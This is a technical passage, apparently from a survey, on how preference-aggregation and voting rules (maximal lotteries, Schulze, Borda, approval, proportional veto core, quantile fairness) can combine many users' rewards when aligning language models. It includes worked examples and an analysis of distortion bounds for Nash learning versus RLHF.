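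Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three types of people and three responses. Type 1 always prefers the second response to the first, type 2 the first to the third, and type 3 the third to the second. On the other pairs, each type is equally likely to choose either response. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a pooled reward model gives the first response a slightly higher score than the others, and a policy trained on it without a penalty always gives that response. The equilibrium policy gives the first and second responses 35% of the time each and the third 30%. Small changes in the population change these probabilities only slightly, but the pooled reward model's highest-scoring response changes to the second as soon as type 1 becomes the most common type.

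Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium better reflects the diversity of preferences, which is true in their example because the majorities form a cycle. With only two responses, a maximal lottery always picks the one that 51% of people prefer, and always picks the other if support falls to 49%. It can also fail to find a compromise. In Zhong and colleagues' example, two halves of the population have opposite rankings, so every pair ties and every lottery is maximal, including one that always picks A.

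Zhong and colleagues also give a version of the maximal lottery for users whose individual preferences may form cycles. They estimate a separate table of pairwise preferences for each party before combining the tables, and allow for uncertainty where a pair has few comparisons. Keeping the parties separate lets a developer give a party with few recorded comparisons the same weight as one with many, but it doesn't break the ties in their example.

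### A rule that limits scale without removing it

A maximal lottery, like the Borda count, depends on the scale of the rewards when it uses the noisy win probabilities from the section on quantiles. If we again treat the four policies as single responses, a random user picks A over B 58% of the time, B over C 51% of the time, and C over A 55% of the time. These majorities form a cycle, although the majorities from the true ballots don't. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 9%, B with 32% and C with 59%. If we divide user 1's rewards by ten, C beats every other policy and the lottery always picks it. With true ballots, C wins both before and after this change.

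Vojnović shows the effect of scale with three agents that train their own policies while observing one another. The central agent has rewards of 6, 0 and 0.3 for three responses, and each of the other two has rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5. An agent's influence depends on how much attention it gets from the others. The central agent's share is 2/8, and each of the others has 3/8.

In every round, each agent improves its policy while staying close to an average of the policies it observes. Vojnović considers two ways of measuring improvement. If the agents compare their responses with a fixed standard, they end up maximising the sum of their rewards, weighted by influence. The central agent adds 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 to the first response's total, and the other two add 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 to the second's, so the first response wins.

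If the agents compare their responses with one another's current behaviour, their policy approaches a maximal lottery over the weighted win probabilities. The central agent is nearly certain to choose the first response over the second, so its preference is about 0.5 above an even chance. Multiplied by its influence of 0.25, this gives about 0.125. The other two agents choose the second response over the first 73% of the time, which is 0.23 above an even chance. Multiplied by their combined influence of 0.75, this gives about 0.17, so the second response wins.

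Raising the central agent's reward from 6 to 6,000 wouldn't change this result, because a win probability can't exceed one. If the other two agents' rewards were halved, however, they would choose the second response over the first only 62% of the time, and their combined contribution would fall to about 0.09, below the central agent's 0.125. The first response would win, even though no agent's ranking had changed. The result switches when the gap between these agents' rewards for the two responses falls to about 0.69.

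Vojnović calls the comparison-based rule ordinal because it uses rewards only through the comparisons they produce. The rule limits the influence of large rewards, but it isn't scale-invariant, because comparison probabilities contain more than a ranking. Counting true ballots would give the second response three quarters of the weighted vote whatever the size of the rewards.

### Control of the menu

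Whoever chooses the policies on the menu can often decide which one wins. In the four-policy example, A wins if the menu contains only R and A. Adding B makes B win, beating A by two votes to one. Adding C makes C win. So each of the three trained policies can win under some menu, just as each could win under the plain sum with some scale for user 1.

A developer can influence the outcome of a pairwise rule only by leaving out the winner or finding a policy that beats it. Adding policies that lose to every other policy has no effect, since a Condorcet winner still wins. Such policies can change the range sum's winner, as the very bad policy G did.

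Plurality is easier to manipulate. Suppose 60 users prefer C to A and 40 prefer A to C. If the developer adds a near-copy of C and C's supporters split evenly between the two versions, A wins with 40 first places against 30 for each version. Under the Schulze method, both versions still beat A by 60 to 40. Tessler and colleagues chose a rule with this property, which they call "independence of clones", so that similar drafts wouldn't split the vote.

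Even a voting rule that handles copies well can't choose a candidate that isn't on the list. The Habermas Machine prevented exact duplicates but had no other mechanism to ensure that its drafts represented a range of views. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues say the drafts should ideally reflect the mix of opinions in the group.

*Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents represent the participants, rank statements and elect one by the Schulze method. An agent can add a statement if it thinks the list lacks an important position. For a shared language model, the equivalent would be to let users or their representatives propose policies, but someone would have to pay to train each proposed policy. An open list can also hurt a minority. If users 2 and 3 proposed a policy that gave each of them 3.01 and user 1 −100, it would beat C by two votes to one.

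When the candidates are responses to a prompt, the model that generates them determines the short list. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) propose Best-of-Nash in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*. The method draws N responses from a base model, estimates the probability that people prefer each response to each of the others, and calculates a maximal lottery over the N responses. It needs no further training and works with models whose parameters are private. In tests on three datasets, it substantially improved on the base model.

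A response that the base model rarely gives may not appear on the menu. If only 1% of its answers are in the dialect that a user wants, a menu of 16 draws has about a 15% chance of including one. Hosseini and colleagues' guarantee is also weaker when some responses are rare. It limits the lottery's shortfall from the true equilibrium, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, to 3εC, where ε is the typical error in the estimated preferences and C is one divided by the base model's probability of its rarest response. If that probability is 1%, the limit is 300ε, which is informative only if the typical error is below a third of a percentage point.

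### Majorities and the status quo

Ballots record whether a user prefers the reference policy R to a candidate, but most voting rules give R no special protection. Putting R on the short list doesn't help user 1, because the other two users rank it last. Users 2 and 3 can impose any loss on user 1 to gain even the smallest improvement for themselves. If they agree about everything, they will also win every later election.

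A developer can protect users with the floor described in the section on baselines, which rules out every policy that at least one user ranks below R. In the four-policy example, this removes C, and B then beats A by two votes to one. Applying the floor requires only the ballots, but it gives every user a veto, so a tiny estimated loss can block a policy even if that loss is entirely due to error.

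A compromise is to require more than a simple majority, for example by replacing R only if at least three quarters of users prefer the new policy. C fails this test because only two of the three users prefer it. In the earlier example with 100 users, the three-quarters rule would almost always accept the new policy, whereas giving every user a veto would almost always block it. However, the rule could leave up to 25 of those users worse off, with no limit on their losses.

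### Voting on each prompt or on whole policies

A developer can hold one election per prompt or a single election among whole policies, and the results may differ even if every ballot is accurate. Suppose three users face three prompts, each with a plain answer and a custom answer. On prompt 1, user 1 gains 10 points from the custom answer, and the other two lose 1 point each. On prompt 2, user 2 gains the 10 points, and on prompt 3, user 3 does.

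The plain answer wins every prompt by two votes to one. But if the custom answer had won every time, each user would have gained 10 points and lost 2. Voting on each prompt separately therefore produces a policy that all three users like less than always getting the custom answer.

Voting on whole policies can avoid this, but the outcome depends on which policies are on the list. The table shows each user's total gain over always giving the plain answer.

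| Policy | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always custom | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Custom on prompts 1 and 2 | 9 | 9 | −2 |
| Custom on prompt 1 only | 10 | −1 | −1 |

If the menu contains only the first two policies, all three users vote for always giving the custom answer. If it also contains the third policy, users 1 and 2 elect that one, which leaves user 3 worse off. Adding the fourth policy creates a cycle. Users 1 and 3 prefer the fourth policy to the third, users 2 and 3 prefer always getting the plain answer to the fourth, and all three prefer always getting the custom answer to always getting the plain one. A maximal lottery gives each of the last three policies a probability of one third. User 1 then gains 9 points on average, and user 3 gains about 1.7. User 1 does better only because the menu contains policies that suit user 1.

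Voting on whole policies, like the whole-policy Nash rule, depends on comparing each user's gains across prompts. If careless choices reduced each user's fitted gain from 10 to 1.5, each user's total gain from always getting the custom answer would fall from 8 to −0.5. All three ballots would then rank the plain policy higher, even though the users' preferences hadn't changed. Voting on each prompt separately avoids this problem.

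Separate elections also require more computation. The developer has to generate several candidates for every prompt and score them for every user, whereas an election among whole policies happens once, before deployment. Training a reward model to reproduce the election results would avoid these repeated elections, but the model may be unable to represent the results. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with three responses whose single feature has values 0, 1 and 2. A reward proportional to this feature can only rise or fall as the feature increases, so it can produce only two of the six possible rankings, and neither puts the middle response first.

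## Voting over every possible policy

A vote on a short list of policies can only elect one that the developer put there. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari and colleagues treat every possible policy as a candidate, including those that choose actions at random. Because there are infinitely many policies, they adapt familiar voting ideas such as ranking and approval to measure volumes of policies instead of counting them.

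### Policies as points

The setting is a Markov decision process, in which a system takes an action in each state and the action influences which state comes next. All users share the states and actions, but each user has their own reward for every state-action pair. For a chatbot that answers single questions, the states are prompts and the actions are responses.

Let d(s, a) be the share of the time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. These shares can't be negative, they sum to 1, and the system must enter each state as often as it leaves it:

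Σₐ d(s, a) = Σ P(s | s′, a′) · d(s′, a′), where the second sum runs over all pairs s′, a′

Any set of shares that meets these conditions describes a policy, because dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of action a in that state. The conditions are all linear, so the points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A user's expected reward is the sum of d(s, a) · r(s, a), which is linear too. The policies that a user likes no better than π therefore lie on one side of a flat cut through the solid, and the user's quantile for π is their share of the volume:

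Fᵢ(π) = vol(policies π′ with Vᵢ(π′) ≤ Vᵢ(π)) / vol(all policies)

Multiplying a user's rewards by ten doesn't move the cut, so every rule built on these quantiles is scale-invariant. The ranking behind them also contains more information than a ballot. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that two reward functions that rank all random policies in the same order can differ only by a positive factor and a shift. Squaring a user's rewards would not change the quantiles of single responses, but it would change the ranking of policies. The volume rules therefore use only rankings but still preserve the proportions within each user's rewards, such as user 1's indifference between B and a 70–30 lottery over A and C.

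The four-policy example fits this setup if R, A, B and C are four actions in a single state. Lotteries over them form a tetrahedron with one policy at each corner. If a lottery is worth v to a user, and v is at least the reward of the user's second choice, then the share of the tetrahedron that the user prefers to that lottery is the product of three fractions. Each fraction is (b − v)/(b − r), where b is the reward of the user's favourite policy and r is the reward of one of the other three. For user 2 and policy B, the fractions are 1/2, 2/3 and 1, so user 2 prefers a third of all lotteries to B.

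| Policy | User 1's quantile | Quantile for users 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| R | 6% | 0% |
| A | 100% | 12.5% |
| B | 89% | 67% |
| C | 0% | 100% |

On the ballots, B was simply everyone's second choice. Measured by volume, it is a closer second for user 1 than for the others.

### Giving groups a veto

Hervé Moulin proposed the proportional veto core in 1981 for finite lists, and Alamdari and colleagues carry it over to the polytope. The idea is that a group containing x% of the users may rule out x% of the space. A group S out of n users blocks a policy if all its members prefer every policy in some region to it, and the region takes up at least

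1 − |S|/n + ε

of the volume, where ε is a small allowance. For instance, 60% of users can block a policy if they agree that slightly more than 40% of the space is better. The core consists of all policies that no group blocks.

In the example, user 1 alone can rule out their least favorite third of the space, which includes C. Users 2 and 3 together can rule out two thirds, which is everything they like less than B. All three users together rule out policies that are worse for everybody than some other part of the space. As ε shrinks, only the lotteries between B and C that give C a probability of at most 45% remain. C won the ordinary election by two votes to one, so the veto core considerably limits this majority's power.

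The core is never empty, and a simple procedure finds a member of it. Users take turns cutting away slightly less than 1/n of the original volume, each removing the part they like least of what remains. The result depends on the order. If user 1 cuts first, the procedure ends near the lottery with 45% C, and user 1 gets about 7.75. If users 2 and 3 cut first, it ends near B, where user 1 gets 14. Whoever cuts last chooses from what the others have left, so a developer would want to draw the order at random.

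### A quantile that everyone can reach

Another rule looks for the policy with the highest minimum quantile. Alamdari and colleagues call a policy q-quantile fair if Fᵢ(π) ≥ q for every user, so a higher q is better. (They also describe such a policy as being in each user's "top q-fraction", which doesn't match the formula. At q = 0.9, the formula puts the policy in the top tenth.)

They prove that some policy always reaches 1/e, or about 36.8%, for every user at once, however many users there are. The policy is the centroid, the polytope's centre of mass. By an inequality that Branko Grünbaum published in 1960, any flat cut through the centroid of a convex solid leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The policies that a user likes no better than the centroid make up one side of such a cut. With ℓ pairs of state and action, the exact guarantee is

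q = ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1)

which is 50% for two pairs, 44% for three and 39% for ten.

No larger number would always work. In an example with one state and three actions, three users each dislike a different action and are indifferent between the other two. Any policy gives at least one action a probability of a third or more. For the user who dislikes that action, the policies that are no better are those that give it at least the same probability. They form a triangle with sides at most two thirds as long as those of the triangle of all policies, so they cover at most (2/3)² = 44% of its area. The published proof instead has each user like one action. Under the formula, that case allows 1 − (2/3)² = 56%, so the proof works only if the rewards are reversed.

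The idea comes from dividing goods that can't be split. *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (Babichenko, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) rates a person's allocation by the share of all random allocations they like no better. It shows that everyone can be guaranteed a constant quantile if the Erdős matching conjecture, an unproved claim about families of sets, is true. Alamdari and colleagues called their own bound for policies twice as good as the resulting 1/(2e). That comparison is out of date, because *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible* (Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran, 2026) raises the figure for goods to 1/e, assuming a "rainbow" version of the conjecture. The result for policies still has the advantage of requiring no conjecture.

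The centroid is a poor policy to deploy. When there is only one state, it gives every action the same probability and ignores the users altogether. The practical rule therefore searches for the highest q that some policy can reach:

1. Pick a trial value of q and find the reward at which each user's quantile equals q.
2. Ask a linear program, a standard optimisation routine, whether any policy gives every user at least that reward.
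3. If so, try a higher q, and otherwise a lower one, halving the remaining interval each time.

Ten rounds are enough to find the best q to within a tenth of a percentage point. The first step takes the most computation, because volumes are hard to compute exactly in many dimensions and the developer has to approximate them by random sampling.

In the four-policy example, the search ends at a quantile of 77% for all three users, far above the guarantee. The lottery picks B with probability 88% and C with probability 12%, close to the 86% and 14% that the Nash rule gives with R as the baseline.

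### Approval, Borda and the hard cases

For approval voting, Alamdari and colleagues set a threshold α, count a user as approving a policy if its quantile is at least α, and choose a policy with the most approvals. A policy's Borda count becomes the sum of its quantiles across users. B and C tied under Borda on the short list of four, but over all lotteries, the highest sum comes from choosing B about 80% of the time and C about 20%.

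| Rule over all lotteries | Probability of C (otherwise B) | User 1's reward | Reward of users 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum quantile | 12% | 12.3 | 2.12 |
| Borda | 20% | 11.3 | 2.20 |
| Proportional veto core | 0% to 45% | 14 to 7.75 | 2 to 2.45 |

A weakness of approval is that it can leave many policies tied. With a threshold of 80%, no lottery satisfies all three users, but many satisfy users 2 and 3. Alamdari and colleagues break the tie by taking the policy with the highest sum of returns (expected rewards), which ensures that no other policy is better for everyone. On the raw rewards, that is the lottery with 16% C. Dividing user 1's rewards by ten changes the choice to C alone, so the tie-break depends on the scale of the rewards. If the developer first range-normalises the returns, as the paper does in its problem setup, the sum picks C whatever the units. The tie-break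 is then the range sum, and it decides most of the outcome.

Finding the approval winner can also be very hard. At α = 1, users approve only their own best policies, so approval becomes plurality. Suppose that each pair of conflicting users has a prompt where only one of them can get the answer they want. A policy can then fully satisfy a group only if no two of its members conflict, so the users who approve the plurality winner form the largest conflict-free group. Finding that group is the maximum independent set problem. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm can guarantee a policy with noticeably more than 1/√n of the highest possible number of approvals.

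Thresholds above 7/8 are hard too. Suppose each user's reward is the sum of the probabilities of two preferred answers, each to a different yes-or-no question. For a policy to beat 7/8 of the space for a user, that sum must exceed 1.5 out of 2, so both answers must have a probability above one half. Only the more likely answer to each question then matters, and satisfying the most users becomes maximum 2-satisfiability, a logic problem with no known fast algorithm. At thresholds up to 1/e, by contrast, the centroid satisfies everyone. The linear program can quickly check whether all users can pass any given threshold, so the difficulty is in choosing whom to leave out when they can't.

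These are worst-case results, and Alamdari and colleagues solve problems of moderate size with an integer program that has one yes-or-no variable per user. They leave open how hard the Borda rule is to compute, but show that a q-quantile fair policy has at least a fraction q of the highest Borda score. A policy's Borda score is the sum of its quantiles across the n users, which is at least qn for a q-quantile fair policy and at most n for any policy.

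### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation with five warehouses, each of which is normal, risky or having an incident. At each step, an inspector either visits one warehouse, returning it to normal, or visits none. An unvisited warehouse moves from normal to risky, and from risky to an incident, with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.8. This gives 3⁵ = 243 states and 6 actions.

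Each simulated user cared about certain warehouses and lost points when an incident occurred in one of them. One scenario had five users who each cared about a different warehouse, and the other had ten users who cared about random subsets of the warehouses. The experimenters multiplied each user's losses by a random factor, from 0.25 to 5 with five users and from 0.25 to 10 with ten. They sampled 500,000 random policies, fitted a smooth curve to each user's returns to estimate the quantiles, and averaged the results over 10 instances.

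The Gini index is 0 when all users do equally well and rises with inequality. Nash welfare here is the geometric mean of the users' scores.

| Rule | Gini, five users | Nash welfare, five users | Gini, ten users | Nash welfare, ten users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Highest minimum return | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 80% approval | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
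| 90% approval | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Maximum quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

With five users, the plain sum gave almost no weight to one of them, while the maximum-quantile rule treated them nearly equally. With ten users, the maximum-quantile rule again had the lowest inequality, but its Nash welfare was slightly lower than that of Borda and approval.

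These figures are less independent than they look, because both measures use range-normalised returns. Normalising removes the random factors, so a rule that responds to them will usually look unfair. If the factors had represented real differences in how much people lost, it would have been right for the plain sum to reflect them.

The comparison also leaves out the strongest competitors. One is the Nash rule with each user's worst policy as the baseline, which maximises the product of the normalised returns and would come first on Nash welfare by construction. The range sum and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule are missing too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the volume rules beat methods that ignore the scale problem, but it doesn't show whether they beat other scale-invariant rules.

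### Is volume neutral?

Using volume still means choosing a reference distribution. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* argues that a voting rule that ignores the names of the options must implicitly weight them equally, and that for a continuous space this means a uniform distribution. But which distribution counts as uniform depends on how we describe the space.

Suppose a reply starts with "yes" or "no", and that "yes" has three possible continuations and "no" has one. If we treat the four complete replies as the actions and draw a policy uniformly, it says "yes" three quarters of the time on average. If we draw the probabilities word by word, it says "yes" half the time. Both descriptions cover exactly the same policies. (The warehouse paper mentions only "random policies", and drawing each state's action probabilities at random isn't generally the same as sampling the polytope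 evenly.)

The four-policy example is just as sensitive. Listing C twice doesn't change which rewards users can get, but it turns the tetrahedron into a four-dimensional solid with more of its volume near C. User 1's quantile for any given lottery therefore rises, while the other users' quantiles fall. The maximum-quantile rule compensates by raising C's total probability from 12% to 31%, which lowers user 1's reward from 12.3 to 9.6. Exact copies are easy to remove, but a language model's near-copies cause the same problem here as they do for ranks over responses.

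Most policies in the space are also useless. Take a prompt with 100 possible responses, of which a user likes only one. A policy that gives this response just 5% of the time already beats 99.4% of all policies for that user. With 100,000 responses, giving the right one once in 10,000 times is enough to beat 99.995%. The policies worth choosing between then make up a tiny part of the space, where a sample of 500,000 policies may contain no examples and the fitted curve has to extrapolate. The 1/e guarantee means little here, since a language model that produced random text could meet it.

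Uniform volume also puts users with unusual tastes at a disadvantage, for a reason unrelated to how much they care. Suppose one user likes any of 50 responses out of 100, and another likes only a single response outside that set. If each user's reward is 1 for a liked response and 0 otherwise, the Nash rule with a baseline of zero gives each of them a liked response half the time. The maximum-quantile rule does so for the second user only about 21% of the time. Random policies rarely produce the response that user likes, so a policy that produces it even occasionally ranks very high for them.

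### What could replace volume for a language model

A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute with its polytope. Alamdari and colleagues say their methods need further advances to scale beyond thousands of users, states and actions, and applications of the volume rules to language models are hard to find. A developer could restrict the space to mixtures of a few trained policies, as in the four-policy example. The quantiles are then easy to compute, but the result again depends on a menu, and listing C twice showed how much power that gives whoever writes it.

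*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, which Procaccia co-wrote, is the most direct follow-up. It uses the veto core for statements instead of policies, and replaces volume with a probability distribution over statements, such as a language model's output for a given prompt. A group can block a statement if its members all prefer alternatives that together carry enough probability. For example, suppose a model writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. Even a small minority can block the insults, whereas the Schulze method would elect an insult that a slight majority preferred.

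The algorithm doesn't need to calculate volumes. It samples a batch of statements, then repeatedly draws a random voter, who removes their least favourite, until one statement remains. The number of samples grows with 1/ε² but doesn't depend on the number of voters. For ε = 0.1 and 95% certainty, the formula gives about 10,800 statements, though small samples did well in tests. The tests covered six political topics. Each run used 100 voters and 100 statements simulated by a language model, and each rule had access to only 20 of each. The smallest ε at which no group blocks the winner averaged at most 0.0014 for a related veto method, between 0.003 and 0.011 for Schulze, and between 0.013 and 0.087 for plurality. The veto method was bound to do well on this measure, which is the veto core's own standard, but it is more informative that it did so with access to only a fifth of the voters and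 statements.

The paper acknowledges that someone must choose the distribution and that voters must find it broadly acceptable. A uniform distribution fails in one of its examples, where the options are all the numbers from 0 to 1, 99 voters like only 0, and one voter likes only 1. The two options that matter have no volume, so a rule based on volume may pick neither. The paper suggests using a base model's output as a fairly neutral choice, or statements written from the perspective of randomly drawn voters. Another proposal weights each option by its average utility, after scaling every voter's utilities to total 1. That would reintroduce part of the original problem, because adding a constant to one voter's utilities before the scaling would make that voter's contribution more even across the options, and the constant can't be inferred from the voter's choices.

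A test in the same paper gives reason for caution about treating a language model as neutral. When the model wrote the common-ground statements itself, they did well with a mixed population but much worse with only conservative voters, sometimes worse than a random choice. Giving the model descriptions of the voters helped, but ε was still about ten times that of the veto method.

In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) combine the users' reward functions directly instead of voting over policies. They assume that each user scores items by a weighted sum of features. They scale each user's list of weights to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and choose the direction with the smallest average squared angle to the users' directions. By their standard of fairness, a type of user who makes up 40% of the population should agree with the resulting ranking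 on at least 40% of pairs of items.

Suppose the weights of 60% of users point one way and those of the other 40% point 170 degrees away. Averaging the weights gives a direction that agrees with the majority on 90% of pairs and with the minority on 16%. The angular mean lowers the majority's agreement to 62% and raises the minority's to 43%. Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean always meets their standard if items are spread evenly in all directions. In three real datasets, users agreed so much that every rule the researchers tried met the standard easily, and the angular mean helped only after the researchers selected users who disagreed more.

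The assumption about how items are spread plays the same role as uniform volume in the polytope. Stretching one feature, say by measuring length in words instead of pages, changes the angles between users and can change the compromise, even if the users' weights are adjusted to keep every individual ranking the same. Baharav and colleagues report that the method tolerated uneven distributions in their experiments, but someone still has to choose the features' units.

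## Strong feelings that these rules cannot see

Suppose a developer must choose between two policies for 100 users. The brief policy gives shorter answers and leaves out most warnings about drug interactions, while the detailed policy includes them. For 51 users, the brief policy is better by 1 point. The other 49 take several medicines, and for them the brief policy is worse by 100 points. Assume for now that a point means the same for everyone.

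| Rule | If the 49 users would lose 100 points each | If they would lose 1 point each |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Detailed | Brief |
| Majority vote or Borda count | Brief | Brief |
| Range sum | Brief | Brief |
| Nash rule, from each user's worst policy | Brief with probability 0.51 | Brief with probability 0.51 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, from the same baseline | Brief with probability 0.5 | Brief with probability 0.5 |

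On the plain sum, the brief policy gains the majority 51 points in total and costs the minority 4,900. With only two policies, the Nash rule from each user's worst policy again matches the draw of a random user, so the brief policy has a probability of 0.51 whatever the size of the loss. (The veto core picks the same lottery.)

Only the plain sum responds to how much the minority would lose. Critics of scale-invariant rules can argue as follows:

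1. A fair rule gives more weight to users who have more at stake.
2. A user's stake is the difference in reward between the policies, on a scale that all users share.
3. Scale-invariant rules ignore how one user's differences compare with another's.
4. Scale-invariant rules are therefore unfair when users' stakes differ.

Premise 3 is true by definition. Some invariant rules use the proportions within a user's rewards, but with only two policies there are no such proportions, so the rules can use only each user's ranking. A defender of these rules has to challenge premise 1 or premise 2.

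### Harsanyi's sum and power in proportion to stakes

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of the sum in two papers, from 1953 and 1955. In the first, he imagines someone choosing for a society without knowing which member they will be, with an equal chance of being each. If this person maximizes expected utility, they pick the option with the highest average utility. In the example, the brief policy gives them a 51% chance of gaining 1 point and a 49% chance of losing 100, for an expected loss of 48.49 points, so they choose the detailed policy.

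Karni and Weymark's argument for the range sum relies on the theorem on weighted sums in the 1955 paper. The theorem excludes the product because it assumes that society, like each user, follows expected utility. Suppose only one of two users can get the answer they want, which is worth 1 point to either of them. Under expected utility, a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is as good as either outcome. The sum is 1 whether the first user gets the answer, the second user gets it, or a coin toss decides. The product is 0 if either user gets the answer for certain, but 0.25 for the coin toss.

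Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer because it gives both people a chance. The survey by Halpern and colleagues gives an example without lotteries, in which one response gives everyone a utility of 2 and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but the product is higher for the first response. Both examples show that someone can reject the sum even when utilities are fully comparable. However, they concern options with equal totals, so they hardly justify taking 100 points from each of 49 people to give 1 point to each of 51 others.

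In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey defend a political version of premise 1, that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. If each user's vote were weighted by the gap between their scores for the two policies, the detailed policy would win by 4,900 votes to 51. With two options, this vote always agrees with the plain sum, because each side's votes equal the points it would gain. But Harsanyi's argument is about which outcome is better, while the proportional view is about how much say each person should have.

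Exact numbers aren't necessary on either view in this case. Since 51/49 is about 1.04, the detailed policy wins as long as each minority user has at least 5% more at stake than each majority user. A developer who can't tell whether the ratio is 5 or 500 still knows enough to choose. This is a serious problem for scale-invariant rules, because they exclude even a rough comparison that almost everyone would accept.

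Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, though, and dividing the minority's rewards by 100 would be enough to make the brief policy win. Shirali and colleagues say that weighing people unequally requires strong justification, but when reward models are fitted separately, nobody knows which weights are equal. Caradonna and Raines mention a longstanding criticism that Harsanyi was not justified in relying on expected utilities. They reply that, when people's preferences over lotteries are varied enough, every sum in a common unit is the plain sum, the range sum, the Nash rule or a simple combination of these. This supports adding people's utilities in some unit, but the three rules disagree about the brief policy. Caradonna and Raines also do not claim that comparable utilities reflect what people feel.

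### Whether a reward gap measures a stake

Premise 2 is weak when the rewards come from users' choices, because a large gap may only mean that a user chooses consistently. Even if a user picks the same option in all of 1,000 comparisons, we can be 95% confident only that the gap is above about 5.8. The figure of 100 would have to come from somewhere else, such as medical knowledge about drug interactions.

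Some other kinds of data contain more information about intensity. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues consider data with only one comparison per person, which can't distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can, if preferences are structured in certain ways. They also mention asking people for the best of three responses and recording how long they take to choose. Response times are ambiguous, because people may answer slowly when the choice is close or simply because they read slowly.

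*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proposes measuring how strongly people prefer something by how much they are willing to pay for it. It points out that two earlier methods meant to account for intensity still took it from a reward model trained on ordinary choices. Money provides a unit that doesn't depend on those choices. But the same sum matters more to a poor user than to a rich one, so weighting people by what they would pay favours the rich. Caradonna and Raines see limited justification for comparing people's welfare through money, and they cite the economist Paul Samuelson, who called adding up such amounts a "perversion".

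Strong feelings also don't always mean high stakes. In 1975, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the example of a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. However much he wants the monument, he has a weaker claim on other people's help than someone who needs food. If the 49 users cared just as intensely about semicolons, few people would think their 100 points should count as much as a risk of injury.

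These replies show that a developer shouldn't treat fitted reward gaps as measures of what users have at stake. They don't justify using scale-invariant rules when the developer has better evidence of the stakes. A developer who knows that missing warnings can injure people has good reason to give the 49 users more weight, and the rules in the table would ignore that knowledge too.

### What noisy choices reveal

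Rules that use noisy comparisons instead of true rankings respond to intensity, but only within limits. At the standard noise level, the 51 users pick the brief policy 73% of the time and the other 49 practically never do, so it wins only 37% of all comparisons. If the minority stood to lose 1 point instead of 100, the brief policy would win 50.5%.

But if more than about 68.4% of users preferred the brief policy by 1 point, it would win most comparisons no matter how much everyone else lost.

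Aouad and colleagues identify a condition under which the response that wins most noisy choices between two responses also has the higher average utility. Users' departures from the average utility must be symmetric, so that each departure is as common as its opposite. Their "sign estimator" relies on this condition and trains a reward model to predict the winner of each pair instead of the probability of winning. In simulations with personas based on real users, its preferred response differed from the one with the higher average utility in 8% of cases, compared with 12% for the standard method. The condition fails in the case that worries critics, where a small group has far more to lose than the rest have to gain.

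### How much average utility a method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang calculate the worst case. They define a method's distortion as

distortion = largest possible value of (highest average utility of any policy / average utility of the method's policy)

where the largest value is taken over all populations, with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that the method might achieve only half of the possible average utility.

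Every user's utility for every response lies between 0 and 1, and a user prefers y to y′ with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))). Here β, which is the same for all users, measures how consistently they choose and is not the KL penalty coefficient. The results below compare Nash learning from human feedback with standard RLHF and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), both of which rely on a single pooled reward.

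| Method | Distortion without a KL constraint | Distortion with a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | (1/2 + o(1))β | (1/2 + o(1))β |
| RLHF and DPO | At least (1 − o(1))β, at most of order β² | At least exponential in β, and unbounded for some ways of sampling pairs |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least (1/2 + o(1))β | At least (1/2 + o(1))β |

The o(1) terms vanish as β grows. The exact distortion for Nash learning is (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)). No method can improve on this when each user makes one comparison. If users would choose the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the distortion is about 2.34.

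An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 4.6 and 2.3% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The remaining 97.7% give the special response 0 and all others 0.01. The few users with a strong preference exactly balance the many with a weak one, so every comparison is a tie across the population. No method can pick out the special response, even though its average utility is 2.34 times that of the others.

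Nash learning never does worse than this because of the shape of the sigmoid. A very small gap in utility shifts the win probability by about 1.15 times the gap, while the largest possible gap, 1, shifts it by 0.49. A point of utility can therefore count at most about 2.34 times as much (1.15/0.49) for one user as for another. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any alternative, including the policy with the highest average utility, so its average utility can be lower than that policy's by at most this factor.

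The exponential result for RLHF comes from a case with three responses in which almost all comparisons involve a response that the reference policy rarely gives. The pooled reward fits those comparisons well but misorders the other two responses. The KL constraint then makes the trained policy choose mainly between those two.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this failure depends on the mismatch between the distribution of responses people compared and the distribution the reference policy produces. If the two are the same, RLHF with a limit on the size of rewards has a distortion proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. So if a developer collects comparisons of the reference policy's own responses, a pooled reward is much less risky than the exponential bound suggests.

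### What distortion takes for granted

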